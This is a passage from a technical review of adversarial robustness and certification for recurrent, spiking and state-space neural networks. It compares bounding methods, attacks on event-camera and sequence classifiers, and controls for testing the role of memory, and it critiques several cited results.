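For the simple network, the attack needed a change 13 times the certified budget with 4 pieces and 35 times with 14 pieces. From 4 to 14 pieces, the certified budget fell by more than half, while the change needed for the attack grew slightly. A gradient-based estimate of the safe budget, which is not a guarantee, also rose slightly, from 0.083 to 0.093. The widening gap therefore seems to come mainly from the proof method, as Ryou and colleagues concluded for their own certificates.

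With Euclidean norms, the size of the drop depends on whether the budget is stated per frame or in total. The certified change per frame fell by about three quarters, from 0.203 to 0.049. The total allowed change, which is √T times as large, fell by just over half, from 0.41 to 0.18.

Longer sequences also took more computing time. On a server with 16 graphics processors, certifying 1,000 inputs took about four hours for LSTMs with 4 frames and a day for those with 14.

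Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, improve on earlier methods by dividing a range that crosses zero into two cases and proving each separately. This makes the enclosure exact for ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and much tighter for tanh. Each division multiplies the number of cases, so they divide ranges only at the time steps that contribute most to the result. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten strokes, they certified more inputs with division than with the same bounds alone, but this took longer to run.

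### What it costs to cover all frames

Ko and colleagues' POPQORN theorem covers changes to every frame at once, as do the MNIST certificates above. They restricted changes to a single frame only in their experiments on pen strokes and words. Zhang and colleagues are therefore not quite right when, in *RNN-Guard*, they describe POPQORN as a defence against one-frame attacks and their own method as the first certificate against changes to several frames at once.

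RNN-Guard encloses a network's possible states more tightly than an established method that uses a zonotope, which expresses each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. The shared unknowns preserve dependencies between values, but enclosing tanh in a slanted strip can include values that tanh never reaches. RNN-Guard therefore intersects the strip with a box. For an LSTM that classifies film reviews, this raised the share of certified reviews from 6.80% to 14.81% with practically no extra time. For a GRU, another gated recurrent network, the share rose only from 17.38% to 17.83%.

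They also used the bounds during training, so that the network learns weights for which the proof succeeds. The table shows the results for an LSTM with 32 units on film reviews. Every value in every word's representation could change by up to 0.03 at the same time. The one-frame labels follow Zhang and colleagues' description of the earlier methods.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under iterated attack | Certified accuracy | Seconds per pass through the data |
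|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.24% | 44.70% | 0.41% | 9.4 |
| On iterated attacks | 75.95% | 62.14% | 0.65% | 153 |
| One-frame bounds, POPQORN | 74.77% | 38.91% | 0.97% | 461 |
| One-frame bounds, Cert-RNN | 74.61% | 36.19% | 0.69% | 14,393 |
| All-frame bounds, RNN-Guard | 73.94% | 67.61% | 65.29% | 3,487 |

Training against one changed frame left the network less accurate under the all-frame attack than ordinary training did.

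Compared with one-frame training, training that covered all frames lowered this LSTM's clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. For a simple recurrent network on the same data, it lowered clean accuracy by more than eight points, to 67.58% from 76.01% and 76.29% with one-frame training. The running times don't show clearly how much longer it takes to cover all frames, since RNN-Guard was slower than POPQORN but faster than Cert-RNN here. Zhang and colleagues did not certify the same network by the same method for one frame and then for all frames, which would have isolated the effect of the larger perturbation set.

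The paper's results also conflict with each other. A certificate is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack with the same budget. But a stronger attack, which automatically searches for an effective combination of techniques, reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 56.80%, below the certified 65.29%. For a simple network that detects toxic comments, accuracy under this attack was 36.56%, although the certified figure was 76.41%. If the networks, data and budgets were the same, as the paper indicates, either some certificates are wrong or the attack exceeded its budget.

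As printed, the paper's box for tanh encloses the function's inputs instead of its outputs, so code that followed this formula would produce wrong certificates. For inputs between 1 and 2, the box runs from 1 to 2, while tanh lies between 0.76 and 0.96. This may be a misprint, since the corresponding formula for gated networks applies the functions before forming the box. The high certified accuracies are doubtful until someone explains why the two formulas differ.

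Even a correct certificate of this kind has limited meaning for text, because it covers small shifts in the numbers that represent each word but hardly any word substitutions.

### Bounds for spiking networks

Spiking units are difficult to bound with intervals because a tiny difference in input can determine whether a unit fires. Suppose the leaky unit from the earlier examples, with λ = 0.9 and a threshold of 1, receives an input between 0.29 and 0.31 at each step. At step 4, its potential lies between 0.997 and 1.066. If it fires, the potential resets to 0, and otherwise it stays just below 1. An interval has to include everything between these two values, so the bounds at step 5 are 0.29 and 1.21, even though the true potential is always close to one end or the other.

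Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022) developed two kinds of bounds for such units in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*. S-IBP carries intervals forward, as in this example. S-CROWN then works backwards with linear bounds. If a unit may or may not fire, S-CROWN bounds the firing step function between a constant and a sloping line, and the reset between two planes.

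The resulting procedure trains networks but does not certify them against the full budget. For event data, it lets only a random share ε of the input entries change, whereas a true count budget would let the attacker choose which entries to change. Liang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee robustness to a given number k of changes because the search space cannot be bounded. But the space is finite, and one could bound the value of each first-layer unit by assuming that the attacker changes the k entries that affect it most. The bound might become too loose to be useful after the later layers.

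Ordinary images are fed to the network in rate encoding. Training uses the same random numbers for the lower and upper limits, but the network draws new ones when it classifies an image, so the bounds give no guarantee here either.

The bounds loosened with time in these networks too. The networks ran for 10 steps, but Liang and colleagues got the best balance between clean accuracy and tight bounds by calculating the bounds over only 3 steps. Training with bounds over 1, 3 and 5 steps took 2.6, 7.7 and 12.9 times as long as ordinary training.

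They then attacked 300 examples from each dataset. The budget is the width of the range in which a pixel may vary or, for N-MNIST, the share of entries that may change.

| Dataset and network | Attack budget | Clean error, before and after | Error under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.190 | 0.3%, 4.0% | 50.7%, 13.0% |
| N-MNIST, convolutional | 0.0015 | 1.3%, 4.3% | 49.0%, 12.0% |
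| N-MNIST, fully connected | 0.0014 | 3.7%, 3.7% | 48.7%, 18.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0.100 | 10.3%, 16.7% | 52.3%, 34.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0.040 | 10.0%, 13.7% | 19.7%, 22.0% |

The training helped considerably against large perturbations but usually reduced clean accuracy. In the last row, this loss outweighed the benefit, and the network made more errors even under attack than it did without the training. All these figures come from a single gradient attack.

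Among later methods, Seong and colleagues' direct search gives an exact answer for small timing budgets, as does a solver like the one Das used for sigma-delta networks, if it finishes in time. Ding and colleagues based a training method on their stability analysis, penalising the mean square of the perturbation in the membrane potential. This can improve robustness but does not certify individual inputs.

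### Bounds that do not grow with the sequence

Some networks have a bound that holds for sequences of any length. Liu, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input*, call a recurrent network stable if any two states that receive the same frame move closer together by at least a factor λ below 1. If changing a frame by ε can immediately move the state by at most κ · ε, then changes to every frame can move the last state by at most

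κ · ε · (1 + λ + λ² + ...) = κ · ε / (1 − λ)

For the integrator, this is the 10 ε limit mentioned earlier. In a trained network, the bound can be very loose because λ and κ must hold for the worst possible state and frame.

To get a safe budget for a classifier, Liu and colleagues multiply this bound by the largest effect of the output weights and of softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. They compare the result with the smallest distance from a correctly classified example's probabilities to those of another class.

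They tested this on an LSTM that classifies MNIST digits from a series of partial views, which together cover at most 69% of the image. During training, they scaled down the weights whenever the network violated a stability condition. The calculated safe budget for one class was 0.0886. This budget limits changes to the features that another network extracts from each view, so it can't be compared with a budget for changes to pixels.

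The figure also appears to be too high. Liu and colleagues take softmax's largest sensitivity to be 1/√m for m classes, which is 0.316 for ten digits. The correct value is 1/2. If two classes have probabilities close to 1/2, raising one score by a small amount and lowering the other by the same amount changes each probability by half that amount. With this correction, the safe budget is about 0.056.

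In their test, the stable network made no errors at changes up to 0.0886, while an unconstrained network began making errors at smaller changes. Above 0.2, the unconstrained network was more accurate. But they added the same number to every feature, which is only one of the allowed perturbations, so the test could not reveal the mistake in the constant. The stability condition had little effect on clean accuracy, which was 94.56% without it and between 94.04% and 95.05% with it, depending on how strongly they scaled the weights.

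Recent work applies similar ideas to state-space models, whose state follows a linear rule. In selective models such as Mamba, the input also controls how much of the state to keep. *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (2026) covers a single state value that moves a fraction of the way towards a target at each step. It proves that if a perturbation shifts each target by at most η and leaves those fractions unchanged, the state never shifts by more than η, however long the sequence.

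Extending this guarantee to a whole network is harder. Each certificate covers one block of the model and limits changes to that block's normalised input. A certificate for the raw input would have to include the largest sensitivity of the normalisation step, which is at least about 653. For changes as small as one millionth, rounding errors can exceed the certified effect, so a practical certificate must allow for them too.

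Multiplying the largest sensitivity of each layer also gives a loose bound. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can double a change, so the product is 4, but together they leave every change as it was. *LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) passes information about these differences in sensitivity from one state-space layer to the next, which gives a tighter overall bound.

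A more stable state does not necessarily make the output more robust. *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (2025) describes a training penalty for violating a stability condition. On corrupted test inputs, the penalty reduced the average violation from 0.0235 to 0.0051 and the average largest state norm from 0.267 to 0.256, but the forecasts were no more accurate. The inputs had corruptions such as noise and stretches of missing data, so the penalty's effect on robustness to deliberate attacks is still an open question.

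### Exact bounds for simplified forecasters

When the whole model is linear and the perturbation's Euclidean norm across all time steps is limited, the worst perturbation has an exact formula. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, analyse a forecaster with one layer that reads the input and one that produces the forecasts, omitting its nonlinear parts. The forecasts are then y = H · u, where u lists the past values and H is a matrix.

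A perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 1 can change the forecasts by at most the spectral norm of H, its largest singular value. The corresponding singular vector gives the change to each past value that reaches this maximum. For the integrator, H is the single row (0.9^19, ..., 0.9, 1). Its spectral norm is 2.28, and the singular vector gives the same declining changes as in the table.

The formula also shows that an unstable integrator amplifies a perturbation more as the sequence gets longer. If the integrator multiplied its state by 1.1 instead of 0.9, a perturbation with Euclidean total B could move the last state by 14.5 B after 20 steps and 98.7 B after 40. Anand and Pappas point out that an unstable input layer makes the error bound grow exponentially with the length of the input, and an unstable output loop makes it grow with the number of forecast steps.

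In their experiments with a simplified linear forecaster, the error under attack increased with both input length and forecast length. However, the input layer was stable in the runs with longer inputs, and the output loop was almost exactly on the border of stability in the runs with longer forecasts, so these runs do not test exponential growth. Some increase is likely even in a stable model, because a longer input gives the attacker more values to change.

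Anand and Pappas also consider an attacker who may make any change that does not trigger an alarm because, they argue, real attackers worry more about detection than about a norm. The set of such changes neither contains the set allowed by a norm budget nor lies inside it. A large perturbation can go undetected if it cancels out in the signals the detector monitors, while a tiny one can trigger the alarm if the clean input is already close to the threshold.

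They report that training against such attacks made a forecaster of electricity use about 10% more robust than training with a limit on the input. The 10% comes from comparing forecast error per unit of attack norm, which was 0.35 for the first forecaster and 0.39 for the second. But the attacks on the first had a norm of 634 and led to an error of 225 kilowatts, while those on the second had a norm of 397 and led to an error of 154 kilowatts. Because the attacks differed, the comparison does not show which forecaster would do better under the same attack.

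### Guarantees for motion in video

A guarantee can also cover perturbations measured by something other than changes in pixel values. Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, measure a perturbation by its effect on optical flow, the estimated movement of each pixel from one frame to the next. They look for the largest distance in flow within which a classifier's answer stays the same.

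Wu and Kwiatkowska's method replaces the continuous range of flows with a grid. A gradient attack finds a harmful perturbation, which gives an upper limit on the safe distance. A systematic search outwards from the original video gives a lower limit, since it checks the nearest perturbations first. The search covers the flows between grid points only if the grid is fine enough that the label cannot change undetected between them. Wu and Kwiatkowska calculate the required spacing for the input video, but do not derive the corresponding spacing for flows.

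For a video of a hammer throw from UCF101, the lower limit reached 52.95 after 1,000 rounds and the upper limit 5,670 after 20. The search had therefore established a safe distance of less than 1% of the distance at which the attack succeeded. Calculating gradients took about half an hour per frame, and updating the lower limit could take hours once the search had grown.

More recent verification software covers more kinds of network. For example, the paper on the tool *NNV3* (2026) cites separate studies on verifying video classifiers and time series of varying length.

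A distance in flow also leaves out changes that matter to a classifier. Wu and Kwiatkowska found that brightening a frame hardly affected the estimated flow, and they regard this as an advantage because the movement stays the same. But brightness may affect a classifier that takes pixels as input. Two videos can be close in flow and far apart in pixel values, so a guarantee that covers the flow changes made by the search does not imply a guarantee for pixel changes. Wu and Kwiatkowska had to run a separate search for brightness, with its own distance.

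## Tests on other image datasets turned into sequences

Proofs still cover only small budgets or small networks, so researchers mostly measure robustness by attacking networks on standard datasets. Many of these datasets began as still images, and the way an experimenter turns an image into a sequence determines which definitions of robustness a test can tell apart. Temporal MNIST chains different images together. Three other constructions start from a single image:

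- Scanning feeds the image to the network piece by piece, for example one pixel or one row per step.
- Repetition shows the whole image at every step.
- Re-recording shows the image to an event camera and uses the events that the camera produces.

| Construction | One frame holds | A limit of ε per pixel in every frame | What the network needs memory for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | One pixel or row | Equals the ordinary limit for the image | Combining the parts of the image |
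| Repetition | The whole image | Equals the ordinary limit only if every step gets the same perturbation | Nothing |
| Re-recording | The events of one time bin | Is useless if frames hold only zeros and ones | Combining partial views |

### Scanning an image pixel by pixel

Pixel-by-pixel MNIST presents each digit as 784 frames with one value each. A per-step bound of ε therefore allows the same altered images as the usual limit of ε per pixel. Likewise, a total Euclidean bound limits the Euclidean norm of the image perturbation, and a frame-count bound limits the number of altered pixels. Because these limits match, a test of this kind can't show whether a size limit designed for sequences is better than one designed for images. Only the order in which pixels arrive is new, so the network has to retain information from early pixels until the end, and a causal attacker has to alter them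 before seeing the rest, as in Deka and colleagues' test on digits read row by row.

*Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2021) used this task to test whether recurrent networks become less sensitive when random noise is added to their state at every time step during training, but not during testing. Each network had 128 state values and based its answer on the last state. The table gives accuracy under the one-step gradient attack, averaged over ten training runs.

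| Network | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric RNN | 97.5% | 79.4% | 24.7% | 11.4% | 10.2% |
| Exponential RNN | 96.7% | 94.5% | 59.3% | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| Coupled oscillatory RNN | 99.1% | 97.5% | 85.5% | 55.9% | 35.1% |
| Lipschitz RNN | 99.2% | 98.1% | 85.7% | 58.9% | 37.1% |
| Noisy RNN, less noise | 99.1% | 98.8% | 94.3% | 79.6% | 58.3% |
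| Noisy RNN, more noise | 99.1% | 98.8% | 95.5% | 86.8% | 70.6% |

The Noisy RNN is a Lipschitz RNN trained with noise, so the last three rows show the effect of the noise alone. At ε = 0.1, the noise raised accuracy from 58.9% to 86.8%, and it barely reduced accuracy on clean images. An iterated attack would probably have lowered all these figures.

Random noise of the same size reduced accuracy much less. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel has a typical Euclidean norm of 2.8, the same as changing every pixel by 0.1, but the Lipschitz RNN still reached 98.4% accuracy. Lim and colleagues also set a random 10% of the pixels to black or white, a random version of the frame-count bound. Because most MNIST pixels are already black, this changes only about 47 of the 784 frames. Accuracy fell to 73.5% for the Lipschitz RNN and 85.5% for the network trained with more noise.

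Lim and colleagues prove a safe budget that helps explain the benefit. For equal time steps, and slightly simplified, it is

γ = o / (C · (‖Φ_1‖ + ... + ‖Φ_T‖))

Here o measures how far the network's probabilities are from a tie, and ‖Φ_t‖ is the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its state between step t and the end. C covers the immediate effect of a frame on the state and of the state on the output. The result is stated for a total Euclidean bound, but the same argument covers a change of up to γ in every frame at once, since the sum counts each frame in full. Training with a little noise has roughly the same effect as penalising large amplification factors.

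Small factors also make a network forget earlier inputs, but classifying a scanned image requires a long memory. MNIST digits usually leave about four blank rows at the bottom, so the network must retain evidence about the digit for another 112 steps after the last stroke. A single state value that keeps 90% per step would retain less than a hundred-thousandth of that evidence, while one that keeps 99% would retain about a third.

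The blank rows also give the attacker an opportunity that the still image does not. In a recurrent network that stores one value and retains 99% of it at each step, changes to the last 112 pixels account for 68% of the effect of changing all 784, although those pixels are only a seventh of the image and usually contain no part of the digit. A trained network may learn to ignore them, and attacking only the bottom rows would test this.

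### One image shown several times

Repeating an image adds no information after the first step. *Neuronal Self-Adaptation Enhances Capacity and Robustness of Representation in Spiking Neural Networks* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared spiking networks with a conventional network that had the same architecture but no memory, and that received each image once. The conventional network scored 95.71% on CIFAR-10 and 78.31% on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes. The best spiking network in the comparison received each image six times and scored 95.55% and 79.30%. The task doesn't require a memory, although spiking units may need several steps to fire.

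What an attack on repeated images can test is the difference between one perturbation for all steps and a separate one for each. Let g_t be the gradient of the error with respect to the copy shown at step t. For small ε, the largest possible increase in the error is about

ε · ‖g_1 + ... + g_T‖_1 with one repeated perturbation

ε · (‖g_1‖_1 + ... + ‖g_T‖_1) with a separate perturbation for each step

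The bars denote the sum of absolute values. If the gradients for one pixel at four steps are 3, −1, 2 and −2, the repeated perturbation raises the error by 2ε, and separate perturbations at each step raise it by 8ε. If all four gradients have the same sign, both raise it by the same amount.

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Temporal Granularity*, argue that attacks on spiking networks typically average the gradient over time and so miss weaknesses at individual steps. Their Temporal Granularity Attack perturbs each step using that step's own gradient. According to the paper's supplement, this attack outperformed the standard iterated attack by up to 5% on CIFAR10-DVS. Even 5% is a modest gain for an attacker who can choose T times as many numbers, where T is the number of time steps.

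Xu and colleagues also estimate which steps are vulnerable without running an attack. They measure how much a perturbation d_t changes the network's class probabilities p at step t, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For small changes, it is about

½ · d_tᵀ · F_t · d_t, with F_t = E[−∇² log p]

There is no first-order term because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. To save computation, Xu and colleagues replace F_t with the average of ∇log p · (∇log p)ᵀ, which needs only first derivatives. The replacement is exact, although they present it as an approximation. The term they drop is the second derivative of the sum of all probabilities, which is zero because that sum is constant.

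F_t describes how frame t affects the output at step t when the other frames are clean. It leaves out effects on later outputs and the joint effect of changing several frames, so it is closer to a measure of per-frame robustness than of whole-sequence robustness. Xu and colleagues penalise large values of F_t during training. In the supplement's comparison of penalty strengths on CIFAR-10, the best setting gave 90.89% accuracy on clean images but only 4.25% under the iterated attack.

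### Do gradients need to cross time steps?

In *Timestep-Compressed Attack on Spiking Neural Networks through Timestep-Level Backpropagation*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) concluded that information from across all the time steps hardly matters to the attack, which seems at first to contradict Xu and colleagues. They wanted an attack fast enough for live video, which leaves about 33 milliseconds per image. An ordinary gradient attack on their networks had to run forward and backward through all eight time steps. When they cut the gradient's path between steps and treated each step as independent, the attack succeeded about as often as before.

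Their Timestep-Compressed Attack uses this finding. It keeps a single perturbation for the image and works as follows:

1. Run the network for one step, or a short window of steps, on the altered image.
2. Compute the gradient from that window alone.
3. Update the perturbation and keep every pixel within ε.
4. Continue from the network's present state with the new perturbation.
5. Stop when the accumulated error passes a threshold.

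In early steps, few units fire and the gradients are poor. Kang and colleagues therefore start the network with membrane potentials precomputed for each class. With ε = 8/255, the complete attack took up to 56.6% less time than existing attacks at a comparable success rate.

Even without early stopping, the window-by-window attack succeeded more often than the one-step attack that used all time steps. Kang and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, but the comparison favours their method. With windows of one time step, their attack updates the perturbation up to eight times, while the one-step attack updates it once. The extra updates could explain the higher success rate even if gradients across time were useful.

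The two studies vary different parts of the attack, so they don't conflict. Xu and colleagues let the perturbation differ between steps, whereas Kang and colleagues change how they compute the gradient of one perturbation. Suppose a network sees a one-pixel image twice. Raising the pixel at step 1 increases the error in the first output by 2 per unit and, through the membrane potential, the error in the second by 0.5. Raising it at step 2 lowers the error by 3 per unit. The full gradients are therefore 2.5 and −3. Cutting the path through the membrane potential gives 2 and −3, which have the same signs as the full gradients, so the attack does not change. Separate perturbations of size ε raise the error by 5.5ε, while a single repeated one raises it by only 0.5ε.

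Gradients across time plausibly matter little when a network's memory is short. The units in Yang and colleagues' spiking networks keep half of their potential from one step to the next, so a steady perturbation builds up much less than it would in units that keep 90%. Kang and colleagues' finding may not hold for networks with longer memories, or for inputs whose frames differ.

Earlier work also gives reasons for both views. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Bu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that layers in deep spiking networks pass information mostly through their spike rates. *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information* (Hao, Bu and colleagues, 2024) reports that such networks retain both rate and timing information. A direct test would run four attacks on the same network, pairing either one perturbation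 or separate perturbations with either full or cut gradients, with the same number of updates for each attack.

Such a test would also need to use the same surrogate gradient throughout. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the one-step attack's success rate on one CIFAR-10 network ranged from 27.2% to 79.6% when only the surrogate changed. This difference is far larger than the gain from using each step's own gradient. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that stronger attacks raised success rates substantially, and concluded that researchers had significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks.

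### Images re-recorded with an event camera

Because an event camera reacts only to change, either the image or the sensor has to move. For N-MNIST, the sensor made three quick movements in front of each digit within 300 milliseconds. Edges at right angles to the movement trigger many more events than edges parallel to it, so the timing of events depends on the sensor's path as well as the digit's shape. With ten bins per recording, each movement fills about three bins and gives another partial view of the same digit.

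The label still belongs to the image, and a network may not need the order of the views to predict it. Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*, trained a conventional network on N-MNIST frames summed over time, which removes all information about order. They copied its weights into a spiking network, which labelled 85.05% of test recordings correctly. Other spiking networks exceed 98%, but the gap doesn't show that they need timing information, because copying the weights can lower accuracy and the architectures differ.

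Unlike image datasets turned into sequences, DVS-Gesture contains recordings of real movements. Some of its classes differ only in whether an arm circles clockwise or counterclockwise, so a network needs temporal information to separate them. Even so, Büchel and colleagues noted that their network's output depended mostly on where in the picture the movement occurred.

### Changing a few events

The sparse attack in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* is the PDSG-SDA attack that Yu and colleagues compared with retiming. It flips entries of a recording in which each bin holds only zeros and ones:

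1. Compute the gradient for every entry, using a surrogate whose width follows the spread of the units' potentials.
2. Keep the entries for which the only possible flip, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, should raise the error.
3. Take the 10 entries with the largest gradients, then 20 in the next round, 30 in the one after that, and so on.
4. Flip each of these entries alone, measure the real change in the error, and keep the flips that help.
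5. When the label changes, undo the flips with the smallest effects as far as the wrong label allows.

The fourth step matters because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and a flip from 0 to 1 is not tiny. The attack ran on 100 correctly classified recordings from each dataset, with ten bins per recording, and eventually succeeded on all of them. The table shows how many it succeeded on with a limited number of flips.

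| Dataset | Entries per recording | Fooled with fewer than 200 flips | Fooled with fewer than 800 flips | Median number of flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 23,120 | 63% | 99% | 171 |
| DVS-Gesture | 327,680 | 21% | 52% | 770 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 327,680 | 38% | 82% | 303 |

The search is greedy, so fewer flips than it finds may be enough. The limit applies to the total number of flips over the whole recording.

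In one CIFAR10-DVS recording, the attack changed the label from "ship" to "airplane" by flipping 0.05% of the entries, all of them in the first two frames. The paper takes this as a sign that the network relies on those frames to classify the image. That may be right, but the example shows only that altering those frames was enough to change the label. The altered frames may have changed the average over all ten outputs directly, or the units may have carried the effect into later steps. The search may also have settled on early frames even though the same number of flips in late frames would have worked. Repeating the attack limited to two frames at a time would show how much the frames' position matters.

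Memory did affect the attack on CIFAR10-DVS. The researchers trained separate networks that kept different shares of their potential from step to step:

| Potential kept per step | Clean accuracy | Fooled with fewer than 200 flips | Median number of flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.5% | 27% | 402 |
| 50% | 78.2% | 38% | 303 |
| 75% | 78.0% | 57% | 153 |
| 100% | 76.9% | 67% | 106 |

Fewer flips were enough to change the decisions of networks with longer memories. This fits the idea that a flipped event does more harm when its effect lasts longer. But these networks were also less accurate, so their decisions may simply have had smaller margins. Comparing recordings with similar clean margins would help separate the two explanations.

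Longer memory did not help the attacker when the sequence was a repeated image. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2/255 per pixel, the success rate of the best iterated attack fell from 79.7% for networks that kept 25% of their potential to 69.6% at 50% and 68.2% at 100%. One likely reason is that a repeated image builds up in the potential by the same factor as a repeated perturbation, at least until a unit fires, so longer memory gives the attacker no relative advantage. The effect of memory on robustness can therefore depend on how the experimenter builds the sequence.

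With repeated CIFAR-10 images, the attack's success rate did not depend on how many times the network saw the image. On CIFAR10-DVS, however, the number of time bins mattered. With fewer than 200 flips, the attack succeeded on 77% of recordings when there were five bins, but only 5% when there were twenty. Twenty bins contain four times as many entries, so a fairer comparison allows four times as many flips. Even with fewer than 800, the attack succeeded on only 13% of the recordings with twenty bins. The experiment can't distinguish whether the networks with more bins were more robust or the gradient search worked less well on longer sequences.

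### Small percentages and small perturbations

Researchers often report the share of entries an attack changes, which depends heavily on bin width. *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2025) attacks N-MNIST recordings divided into 300 one-millisecond bins. The attack assigns every entry a probability of being flipped and flips the entries whose probability exceeds one half. It then adjusts the probabilities using gradients to lower the pulse count of the original class, make another class win by a set margin, and limit the number of flips. The rounding step has no useful gradient, so the attack passes the gradient through it unchanged.

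The attack succeeded on all 69,369 recordings tested, most of which came from the training set. It changed about 212 entries per recording on average, or 0.0305%, while the sparse attack changed about 207, or 0.90%. The percentages differ by a factor of almost thirty because the first attack used recordings with 300 bins, which have thirty times as many entries as the ten-bin recordings used for the sparse attack.

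The same problem affects the comparison with SpikeFool, the attack by Büchel and colleagues. Raptis and Stratigopoulos report that their attack is better on every measure, including the size of the perturbation. For N-MNIST, they list a change of 0.1845% for SpikeFool, six times their own figure. With the input sizes they give, SpikeFool changes about 256 entries and their attack about 212. For DVS-Gesture, they list 0.0065% for SpikeFool and 0.0018% for their attack, which correspond to about 309 and 855 entries, so their attack changes more entries. Büchel and colleagues report medians and Raptis and Stratigopoulos averages, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable either, but they don't support the claim of smaller perturbations on gestures.

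Which measure is better depends on the purpose. The number of changed entries matters to an attacker who has to insert or suppress individual events. The share of real events that change better indicates whether a person or a filter would notice. Dividing the number of changed entries by all entries, most of which are empty, mainly makes the perturbation look smaller when the bins are narrow.

### Losing frames at random

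Yang and colleagues blanked a random 10% to 50% of the time steps in event recordings, or one to five frames out of ten, a fault that resembles Das's dropped frames. They compared their own KvLIF unit with ordinary spiking units that had either a hard reset, which sets the potential to zero after a pulse, or a soft reset, which subtracts the threshold from it. KvLIF has a second state variable that rises with recent activity. A higher value weakens the unit's input and makes its reset deeper.

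| Dataset and frames lost | Hard reset | Soft reset | KvLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVS-Gesture, none | 96.88% | 96.18% | 98.26% |
| DVS-Gesture, 10% | 95.83% | 96.53% | 97.22% |
| DVS-Gesture, 30% | 90.28% | 94.10% | 96.53% |
| DVS-Gesture, 50% | 60.07% | 89.93% | 94.10% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, none | 77.90% | 77.20% | 79.50% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, 10% | 77.40% | 75.40% | 79.00% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, 30% | 74.00% | 71.50% | 74.70% |
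| CIFAR10-DVS, 50% | 61.60% | 55.10% | 65.00% |

Losing one frame in ten lowered KvLIF's accuracy on CIFAR10-DVS by only half a percentage point, although it removes far more data than the sparse attack changes. The two results come from different networks, but the contrast is so large that which data are changed must matter more than how much. Tolerance of random loss is therefore poor evidence of adversarial robustness.

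It is also poor evidence about memory. A soft reset retains more of the past than a hard one. It helped greatly on gestures when half the frames were missing, but the hard reset did better on CIFAR10-DVS. With half the frames missing, the soft-reset and KvLIF networks lost less accuracy on gestures, which need temporal information, than on CIFAR10-DVS, which was made from still images. The hard-reset network lost more on gestures. Blank frames reduce the total input as well as interrupting it, so some units may have received too little to fire. Replacing each lost frame with a copy of the previous one would keep the total input roughly constant and isolate the effect of the missing information.

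The worst case would be easy to compute here. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten frames, and 637 ways to choose between one and five. Trying all 637 on each of the 1,000 test recordings of CIFAR10-DVS would take 637,000 runs, fewer than the speech audit needed for its one-event moves. The result would be exact and would not depend on gradients. It could also differ greatly from the average. If every recording had a single harmful choice among the 252, losing five random frames would lower accuracy by only 0.4%, while an attacker who chose the frames could fool the network every time.

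### Controls that would show the role of memory

A network can classify a sequence accurately without using the order of the frames, and an attack can succeed without exploiting the network's memory. If shuffling the frames only at test time lowers accuracy, the trained network depends on their order. If a network trained on shuffled frames is as accurate as one trained on ordered frames, the dataset doesn't require order.

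Shuffling can test different things depending on how the images were turned into sequences. It has no effect on repeated clean images, because all frames are the same. For scanned images, the usual method is to apply one fixed random order to all pixels and retrain, as Lim and colleagues did. The set of allowed images stays the same, so a difference in robustness must come from how the networks learn and process the order. For re-recorded images, an experimenter can shuffle the time bins separately for each recording.

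A network can rely on timing even when the dataset doesn't require it. Yu and colleagues fooled networks on N-MNIST and CIFAR10-DVS by changing only the timing of events, although every label came from a still image. A network that receives only the sum of all frames would be immune to this attack, but not to added or deleted events. Training such a network on the same recordings and attacking it with the same number of flips would show how much of the vulnerability doesn't depend on timing.

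The control for scanned images is an ordinary network that receives all 784 pixels at once. For repeated or re-recorded images, the control is a network that resets its units after every frame and averages the outputs. After retraining, this network still combines the outputs from all frames, but it can't carry the effect of a perturbation from one frame to the next. If it were as easy to fool as the original network, memory would be an unlikely explanation for the original's weakness.

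An even more direct control is to replace the network's state mid-run. In the ship recording, an experimenter could let the network process the two altered frames and then replace all membrane potentials with those from a clean run. The eight remaining frames are clean, so any error that persists must come from the first two outputs. If the correct label returns, the attack needed the altered state to affect later outputs.

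An experimenter can also play a gesture recording backwards by reversing the order of the events and swapping their signs, because a pixel that brightens in the original darkens in reverse. A clockwise circle then becomes counterclockwise. A network that follows the motion should change its answer, while one that relies only on the arm's position would not.
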